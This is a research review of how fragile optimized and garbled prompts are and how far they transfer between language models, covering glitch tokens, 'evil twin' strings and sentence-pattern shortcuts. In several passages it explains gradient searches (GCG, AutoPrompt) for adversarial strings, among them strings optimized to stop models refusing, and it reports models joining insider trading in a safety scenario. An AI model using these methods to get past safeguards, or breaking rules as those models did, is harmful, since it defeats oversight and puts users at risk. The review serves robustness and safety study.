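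It is less clear whether optimized prompts are more fragile than ordinary ones. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) reports that they are. Replacing one token with a placeholder for unknown text generally changed a model's predictions more in optimized prompts than in natural ones, and only a few tokens had no effect. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) instead deleted each token in turn and found that one token had a very large effect and most had little, with a similar pattern in natural prompts. The different methods may explain some of the disagreement, because a placeholder removes a token and also adds something strange, which can change predictions in ways that a deletion would not.

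### The same sentence pattern with different words

A model can also respond to a prompt's form when the words make no sense. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied sentence patterns, which they define by the order of parts of speech. In their main example, a model answers "Where is Paris located?" with "France". It gives the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which follows the same pattern but means nothing.

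To control what the models had learned, they fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo 2 on 21,606 examples based on facts from Wikipedia. Each kind of fact had its own sentence pattern. Facts about countries, for instance, used the pattern of "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with", and the right continuation was "France". They then changed the words and kept the pattern, or rewrote the sentence with a new one. They also tried each version with patterns that belonged to a different subject. The table gives the range of scores across the three sizes:

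| Wording | Pattern from the same subject | Pattern from another subject |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 92–94% | 40–51% |
| Synonyms | 91–93% | 40–43% |
| Antonyms | 90–93% | 41–56% |
| Random words | 13–24% | 24–27% |
| Paraphrase | 53–84% | 44–63% |

In this experiment, the pattern of a sentence often mattered more than its meaning. The models scored almost as well with antonyms, which reverse or spoil the meaning, as with the original wording. The smallest model's score fell to 53% with paraphrases, even though they keep the meaning.

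"Quickly sit Paris clouded?", however, consists of random words in the right order, and the models scored at most 24% on such sentences, so it is not typical of these results. Zewe writes in the MIT News article *Researchers discover a shortcoming that makes LLMs less reliable* that the models often gave the correct answer even when the question was complete nonsense. In the controlled experiment, that was true for antonyms but not for random words.

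The design also pushes the models towards using the pattern. Shaib and colleagues deliberately wrote every sentence as a vague association, so that no word would reveal the subject. But a person's "fundamental association" could be with a birthplace, a job or a religion, and often only the pattern indicates which one is correct in the training data, which makes it the most useful clue the model has. And when a question about a country comes in the pattern for musical genres, it is debatable whether "France" is still the only right answer. The experiment shows that models can tie a subject to a sentence pattern, but not how often ordinary training makes them do so.

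Shaib and colleagues tested existing models on two classification tasks. On one of them, judging the sentiment of short texts, GPT-4o's accuracy with synonyms was 69% for patterns counted as familiar and 36% for the others. This evidence is weak because they couldn't see the training data, so they counted a pattern as familiar if the model answered correctly with its original wording. The "unfamiliar" patterns were therefore those the model had already got wrong, and replacing a few words with synonyms would be unlikely to correct the errors, whatever their cause. The scores also look like averages over very few cases, since GPT-4o's familiar scores on this task are all multiples of 1/16 and Llama 4 Maverick's are all multiples of 1/6.

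Shaib and colleagues call their findings for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because nobody outside the companies can confirm that these models trained on the data in question. The study did not test reasoning models, which might detect that a question is meaningless before answering it.

### The same meaning in different words

A failure that depends on meaning should recur when someone rewords the prompt. *PersistBench* (2026), which tests how models use stored memories about a user, checks this for leakage, in which a memory from one area affects a reply about another. On 50 samples, paraphrasing changed the failure rate from 36% to 34% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from 70% to 64% for Llama 4 Maverick, and from 68% to 76% for Gemini 3 Pro. *ManagerBench* (2025), which tests how models weigh safety against business goals, reports similar stability, with rewording of the goals changing scores by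 at most about five points in four models.

These figures are reassuring about the benchmarks but are weaker evidence about individual prompts. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's 36% and 34% correspond to 18 and 17 failures out of 50, and the two sets of failures could be nearly identical or not overlap at all. Measuring transfer across wordings requires checking whether the same prompts fail again when reworded.

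In Kelly and colleagues' results, the original questions and their variants were about equally hard for the 12 best models, with consistency scores that never differed by more than 4.5 points. But failures within a group of related questions were only weakly correlated, at 0.09 to 0.20, where 1 would mean that questions in a group always failed together. Strict paraphrases might fail together more often than these variants did.

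The largest published test of a single prompt and its rewordings looked at whether models broke a rule, not whether they produced incoherent text. *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data* describes the test, which was based on a well-known 2023 scenario in which a model should refuse to take part in insider trading. The testers wrote 200 versions of the prompt with the same meaning. Fifty were much shorter than the original, 50 slightly shorter, 50 slightly longer and 50 much longer. They sent each version to each model 100 times.

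Claude Sonnet 4 never broke the rule in any version. Qwen 3 broke it about 31% of the time with the published prompt and about as often with versions of similar length, but almost never with much shorter or much longer ones. Llama 3.3 broke it more than 85% of the time with the published prompt and hardly ever with much shorter ones. With versions of similar or greater length its rate was lower than 85% on average and varied widely from one version to the next. (One passage in the post has Llama 3.3 nearly always refusing the much longer versions too, which contradicts its own results section.)

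The post calls these failures prompt-specific, and suggests that the published prompt appeared in the models' training data and made them more likely to fail on it. The first claim is too strong for Qwen 3. If rewordings of similar length cause failures about as often as the original, the failure doesn't depend on the exact prompt. Something that varies with length must matter, such as how much detail or pressure the scenario contains. A much shorter version has to leave some of that out, so it may differ from the original in a way that affects the failure rate. Llama 3.3 provides better evidence that the original wording has a special effect.

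It is also uncertain whether seeing the published prompt in training contributes to these failures. Claude Haiku 3 and several other older models also did worst near that prompt, although their training data came from before its publication. The post's explanation for these models is that the prompt happens to combine a length, structure and framing that work well on many models. That could be true of Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3 too. A proper test would require two copies of one model, only one of which had seen the prompt in training.

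### Isolated faults or a wider weakness?

When a failure disappears after a small change to the prompt, the fault may be isolated. A faulty token is the best example. The cause is one entry in the model's vocabulary, so a sentence with a different word in the same place works normally, and splitting the original word into other suitable tokens usually removes the failure. A developer can fix the problem by repairing that one token.

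But a narrow trigger can also be the only example the test found of a wider weakness. If 50 paraphrases all give normal results, nearly 6% of similar ones could still fail, and other kinds of paraphrase remain untested.

Most optimized prompts stop working after one random edit, but there are many of them. Cherepanova and Zou's search found working prompts for hundreds of different sentences. Blocking any one prompt would hardly help, because another search would probably find a different one.

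Knowing the cause of a failure helps show whether it depends on the exact prompt, because researchers can then predict new triggers that look nothing like the first. Yona and colleagues traced the repeated-word failure to particular neurons, then found sequences without repetition that affected the same neurons. If a proposed cause doesn't help researchers predict new triggers, it may describe only the original prompt.

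A repair can provide similar evidence if it also works on cases it didn't target. Ghosh and Jyothi fine-tuned models on varied tokenizations of English text, which made them more robust in other languages as well. This suggests a shared weakness in how the models handle unusual tokens, rather than a separate fault in each language. GlitchPatch can't provide this kind of evidence because it only changes the tokens on its list. If Anthropic did fix the divider failure in Opus 5 in August, outsiders can't tell whether the fix blocked a few prompts or made the model treat a user's message as complete again.

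## Does a prompt that breaks one model break another?

Some prompts that make one model produce nonsense do the same to others. The models may share a tokenizer and therefore the same faulty tokens, in which case the prompt should not work on models with a different vocabulary. They may share training, because they learned from the same text or because one is a later version of the other, in which case the prompt should work on models in the same family. Or they may have separately learned similar internal features, so that the same strange string affects both. Of these explanations, only similar features would explain why a prompt also works on a model with a different tokenizer and unrelated training.

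### The same vocabulary

OpenAI has used the same set of about 200,000 tokens since GPT-4o. GPT-5's weights are private but those of gpt-oss are public, so anyone can look for suspicious tokens in gpt-oss and try them on GPT-5. A researcher did this in September 2025. When asked to repeat one of the tokens, an Abkhaz word for "population", GPT-5 wrote a Malayalam word that apparently means "people". The language was wrong but the meaning was close, so GPT-5 had probably learned something about the token.

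Among gpt-oss tokens not written in plain English characters, many of those with the longest embeddings were spam from Chinese gambling and adult websites, or words in languages such as Abkhaz, Armenian and Thai. The usual sign of an untrained token is a short embedding, and it is unclear why these were so long.

The researcher took the 50 Chinese tokens with the longest embeddings and asked five OpenAI models to name each token's language and translate it into English. Each model got four tries per token. The published results cover 49 tokens:

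| Model | Right all four times | Right one to three times | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 18 | 12 | 19 |
| GPT-5 mini | 4 | 13 | 32 |
| GPT-5 nano | 8 | 13 | 28 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 12 | 19 | 18 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10 | 13 | 26 |

The researcher used Claude 4 as a control, and it always answered correctly, so the phrases are not hard in themselves. Claude has a different tokenizer, which presumably splits the phrases into shorter and more familiar pieces. The phrases may also have appeared more often in Claude's training data.

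Eleven tokens made all five OpenAI models fail on all 20 tries. If each model had failed on an unrelated set of tokens, only one or two would have done so. Results from gpt-oss-120b also help to predict GPT-5's. GPT-5 never got the right answer for 15 of the 26 tokens (58%) that gpt-oss-120b always failed on, compared with 4 of the other 23 (17%).

The prediction is far from certain, though. GPT-5 was right all four times on five tokens that gpt-oss-120b never got right. A shared vocabulary only ensures that both models receive a string as the same token number. Each model has its own embedding for that number, and the embedding's quality depends on how often the token occurred in that model's training text. Tokens with more search results on the code-sharing site GitHub tended to get more correct answers (a rank correlation of 0.45, where 1 would be perfect agreement), which fits this explanation.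 The earlier comparison of GPT-NeoX and OLMo fits it too, because they share a tokenizer but not their training data and differ greatly in how many faulty tokens they have.

Two models can also fail on the same token in different ways. "CHKERRQ" comes from the name of a function in the programming language C. GPT-4o sometimes came close to spelling it, while GPT-4o mini could not reproduce it and, when asked for a poem containing it, wrote about the word "terminate". Another token was once the default username on Japanese baseball forums. GPT-4o sometimes invented random meanings for it, while GPT-4o mini invented meanings related to baseball. Checking only whether a second model gives the same wrong answer would miss such cases.

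### Models from the same family

All five models in that test come from OpenAI, so they may share training data as well as a tokenizer. The same difficulty arises with the July 2026 failure, in which Claude continued a user's unfinished message. According to *What Claude Saw Below*, the failure mostly affected Opus 5 and its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Anthropic describes Opus 5 as an upgrade to Opus 4.8, which suggests the two are closely related but doesn't establish that they share a base model.

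It is much less clear which models are immune. Nicholls called their own investigation more exploratory than rigorous, and one LessWrong commenter also got the effect from Claude Fable. Austin's Nerdy Things made the only systematic measurements, all of Opus 5. Checking another model would take little work. Opus 5 usually wrote a document when sent three hyphens without a system prompt, so 12 normal replies from another model to the same prompt would be good evidence that it fails less often.

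If only the two Opus models fail, the cause could be their pre-training text, their post-training examples or the software that formats messages for them. Their outputs could help narrow this down. Opus 5 completed the unfinished title "# The Archivist of" with something missing or unmade in 15 of 24 calls, but completed "# The Potter of" that way in only 1 of 24. If Opus 4.8 showed the same pattern and models from other companies did not, shared training would be a likely reason. A formatting fault could make a model continue the user's text, but it would not explain such a specific pattern in the continuations.

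### Unreadable prompts that act like readable ones

Models from different companies are less likely to share a tokenizer or training examples, so if an unreadable string affects them all in the same way, similar internal features are a more plausible explanation. Much of the evidence comes from strings that make models behave sensibly, which researchers find by taking an ordinary prompt and searching for gibberish with the same effect.

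Melamed, McCabe and colleagues call such strings "evil twins" in *Prompts have evil twins*. They measure how closely a substitute prompt $p$ imitates the original prompt $p^*$ with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$d_{KL}(p^*\Vert p)=\mathbb{E}_{d\sim P(\cdot\mid p^*)}\left[\log P(d\mid p^*)-\log P(d\mid p)\right]$$

Here $P(d\mid p)$ is the probability that the model replies to $p$ with the text $d$, and the average is over replies to the original prompt. Suppose a model gives one of two replies to the original, each half the time, and the substitute changes their probabilities to 25% and 75%. The divergence is then $0.5\ln(0.5/0.25)+0.5\ln(0.5/0.75)$, or about 0.14. It is zero if each reply is equally likely under both prompts.

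Occasional nonsense raises the divergence only slightly. If a substitute produced gibberish half the time and otherwise gave the original's replies in their usual proportions, each of those replies would be half as likely as with the original, and the divergence would be only $\ln 2$, or 0.69.

To build a twin, Melamed and colleagues followed three steps:

1. They had Vicuna 7B write 100 replies to an ordinary request.
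2. They showed the replies to GPT-4 and asked it for a request that could have produced them.
3. They started from GPT-4's guess and used GCG, the gradient search that swaps one token at a time, to make the 100 replies as likely as possible.

Making the replies more likely lowers the estimated divergence, because the original prompt's part of the formula stays fixed during the search.

One original prompt was "Describe the star formation process." GPT-4's guess at it, "What leads to the creation of new stars?", had a divergence of 16.3. The search produced a garbled string containing "cation of stars efect", which had a divergence of 4.4. A typical reply to the original was about 80 times less likely after the garbled string than after the original itself, and about 12 million times less likely after GPT-4's question. These factors are large partly because they apply to whole replies, so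 small differences at each word multiply. They also reflect wording as much as meaning, since a model can answer GPT-4's question well in other words. The string from the search had a lower divergence than GPT-4's guess in about 92% of 100 such comparisons.

Melamed and colleagues then sent 100 twins built on Vicuna 7B to 14 models, including Vicuna 7B itself. GPT-4 rated how well each reply answered the original request, from 1 (not at all) to 3 (faithfully). The results for seven of the models show the range:

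| Model | Rated 3 | Rated 2 | Rated 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B (used in the search) | 71 | 22 | 7 |
| Gemini Pro | 75 | 8 | 17 |
| Mistral Small | 67 | 12 | 21 |
| Llama 2 7B | 64 | 28 | 7 |
| GPT-4 | 62 | 7 | 31 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 54 | 8 | 38 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 36 | 5 | 59 |

Over half of the twins got the top rating on every model except Claude 3 Haiku. A rating of 1 doesn't necessarily mean the model produced nonsense, because a model that asked what the user meant would also fail to answer the request.

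Similarity between related models explains some of the pattern. Vicuna 7B is a fine-tuned version of Llama 2, and both Llama 2 models had only 7 or 8 ratings of 1. But OpenHermes 2.5, which is built on a Mistral model, had just 5. Gemini Pro got more top ratings than the model the strings were built for, perhaps because it is better at recovering the meaning of a garbled request. Many of the strings still contain plenty of clues to that meaning. For example, the twin of a request about a car-sharing service includes the words "data model for a driver".

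Another test used Pythia, a family of models trained on the same data in the same order and differing only in size. Melamed and colleagues built twins on each size up to 6.9 billion parameters and measured how much the divergence changed on the other sizes. Twins built on larger models worked very well on smaller ones, but those built on smaller models worked less well on larger ones.

### How much comes from the original words?

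If a garbled prompt still contains the key words of the original, a second model may simply recognize them. Testing this requires comparing the garbled prompt with the same words in random order. Duan, Zhao and colleagues made this comparison in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*.

They searched for strings that models could translate back into the original text. The search looks for the string $x$ that maximizes

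$$\sum_{M}\sum_{t}\log P_M(S\mid x,t)$$

where $S$ is the original text, $M$ runs over the models in the search, and $t$ runs over instructions to reconstruct the text. They used Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. The search started with the original words in random order and some exclamation marks among them. At each step, each model's gradients suggested changes to single tokens, and the program kept the candidate that did best on both models together. It passed candidates between the models as text, because their tokenizers differ.

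To test the strings, they had GPT-3.5 invent facts about things that don't exist, so that a model couldn't answer from memory. They garbled the facts but asked about them in plain English. The table gives the share of questions that each model answered correctly:

| Model | Original text | Shuffled words | Optimized string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B (used in the search) | 89% | 55% | 93% |
| Vicuna 7B (used in the search) | 96% | 40% | 86% |
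| Llama 3 8B | 99% | 29% | 63% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98% | 35% | 65% |
| Llama 3 70B | 97% | 73% | 93% |
| GPT-3.5 | 98% | 73% | 93% |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 61% | 88% |

The five models not used in the search averaged 80% with the optimized strings and 54% with the shuffled words, so the search made the strings easier for those models to interpret too. Some of the gain may have come from putting words back into a more helpful order. Duan and colleagues describe the results as on par with natural language, which overstates them for Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B.

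On 100 easy maths problems, the same five models averaged 88% with the original text, 54% with the optimized strings and 27% with the shuffled words. The two models used in the search scored 31% with the optimized strings. As with Gemini Pro, a new model may perform better just because it is more capable.

Duan and colleagues also removed tokens one at a time and found that those with the most effect on Llama 3 8B's internal state were mostly words from the original text. The model's representation of a garbled passage moved closer to its representation of the original after it processed the question, which suggests that it used the question to infer how the words fit together. When the researchers excluded the original words from the search, the resulting strings worked much worse.

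The strings seem to have something in common besides familiar words. Duan and colleagues fine-tuned four models on garbled maths problems, and the models then solved 32% of new garbled problems, compared with 21% after fine-tuning on plain-English versions of the same training problems. Training on some garbled strings helped the models with others, so the search must leave some regular pattern that a model can learn.

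### Machine-made prompts that worked badly elsewhere

Earlier experiments found much weaker transfer. In *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?* (2023), Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues tested prompts that make a model fill in a missing fact, such as Dante's birthplace. They used AutoPrompt, the forerunner of GCG, to find a five-token prompt for each of 41 kinds of fact, then tested each model's prompts on other models. Prompts made for BERT-base, a small model from 2018, were 50% accurate on that model and 5% accurate on the smallest GPT-2.

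That drop exaggerates the failure to transfer, because GPT-2 was only 11% accurate with prompts made for it. A better comparison is between each model's accuracy with its own prompts and with someone else's:

| Model answering | Its own prompts | BERT-base's prompts | Prompts made with BERT-base and T5-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 50% | 50% | 41% |
| RoBERTa-base | 40% | 32% | 36% |
| DistilBERT | 30% | 16% | 15% |
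| T5-large | 42% | 32% | 45% |
| GPT-2 (smallest) | 11% | 5% | 10% |
| GPT-2 XL | 15% | 18% | 20% |

Most models did worse with BERT-base's prompts than with their own, but GPT-2 XL did slightly better. None of the GPT-2 scores means much, because always giving the most common answer for each kind of fact would be right 27% of the time.

The last column comes from a search that used BERT-base to generate changes and T5-large to select among them. Across 15 models, these prompts were 29% accurate on average, compared with 27% for prompts made using BERT-base alone. Combining models didn't always help. Using T5-large to generate changes and a medium-sized GPT-2 to select among them gave an average of 16%, compared with 19% for T5-large alone.

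Rakotonirina and colleagues also found that prompts made on larger models tended to lose more accuracy when used on other models, which seems to conflict with the Pythia result. However, they compared models with different designs and training data, whereas the Pythia models differ only in size. They had no clear explanation for the pattern.

*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports a test of a system prompt optimized to make one model more accurate at judging whether one statement follows from another. When researchers gave the prompt to 11 other models, their accuracy fell by 1.4 points on average, and about 90% of their answers stayed the same. A prompt that corrects one model's mistakes therefore doesn't usually correct another's. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (2024), Meade, Patel and Reddy found that strings optimized to stop models from refusing requests also transferred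 inconsistently among 13 open models.

### Why the results differ

The results disagree partly because the searches select for different things. An evil twin has to make 100 varied replies likely at once, and a string in an "unnatural language" has to let a model recover a whole passage. Both goals favour strings that carry the original's meaning, which other models can also use. AutoPrompt selects for accuracy on one kind of fact, so it may find a combination of tokens that raises accuracy only because of a quirk in the model used for the search.

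The text a search starts from also matters, because changing one token at a time can leave much of it in place. The twins in the 14-model test started as GPT-4's readable guesses, and Duan and colleagues started with the original words.

The evidence is mixed on whether using several models in the search also helps. It should, because a change that exploits a quirk of one model is less likely to work on another. Pairing BERT-base with T5-large worked, but pairing T5-large with GPT-2 did not, and the evil twins transferred well after a search on Vicuna alone. Duan and colleagues didn't report how well strings found with only one model transferred, so the contribution of the second model is unknown.

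The prompts that transferred best in the 2023 experiment also contained the most real English words. Such words made up 86% of the prompts found using BERT-base and T5-large together, compared with 82% for BERT-base alone, 72% for T5-large and 69% for the medium-sized GPT-2. A later study of Pythia's optimized prompts by Rakotonirina and colleagues suggests why real words might help prompts transfer. Digits, punctuation, code fragments and the like accounted for 47% of the tokens the researchers could delete without changing the model's output, but only 24% of those they had to keep. When only a few replacements worked for a token, they tended to be related to it in meaning, such as "Iran" for "Tehran". The tokens needed to produce the output are thus often ordinary words, which other models have also learned.

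The measured transfer rate can depend heavily on what counts as transfer. *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (2023) reports a test of 100 three-token prompts, each of which made GPT-2 write a particular two-token toxic phrase. On GPT-3, 4% of them produced exactly the same phrase, 21% produced something toxic, and 50% produced the first token of the phrase.

The high rate for the first token fits the later finding that the last token of an optimized prompt often forms a common pair with the first word of the output. Two models trained on similar text would both learn such pairs. The rest of the output depends more on the unusual combination of tokens before it, which the models may handle differently.

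GPT-4 rated the evil twins more leniently than an exact-match test would, accepting any wording that answered the request. The models in that test were also far more capable than BERT or GPT-2. Newer models can often interpret a misspelled or scrambled request, which raises the transfer rate for strings that carry a meaning. The same ability could lower the transfer rate for prompts meant to cause nonsense, because a more capable model is more likely to find a sensible interpretation or ask what the user meant.

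A search for prompts that produce nonsense also doesn't favor words that other models would recognize. Whether a prompt transfers should depend on how it causes the failure. Many models tend to continue a repeated pattern, so a prompt that starts a loop with a row of asterisks is more likely to work on other models than one that depends on how a single model responds to an odd combination of word fragments.
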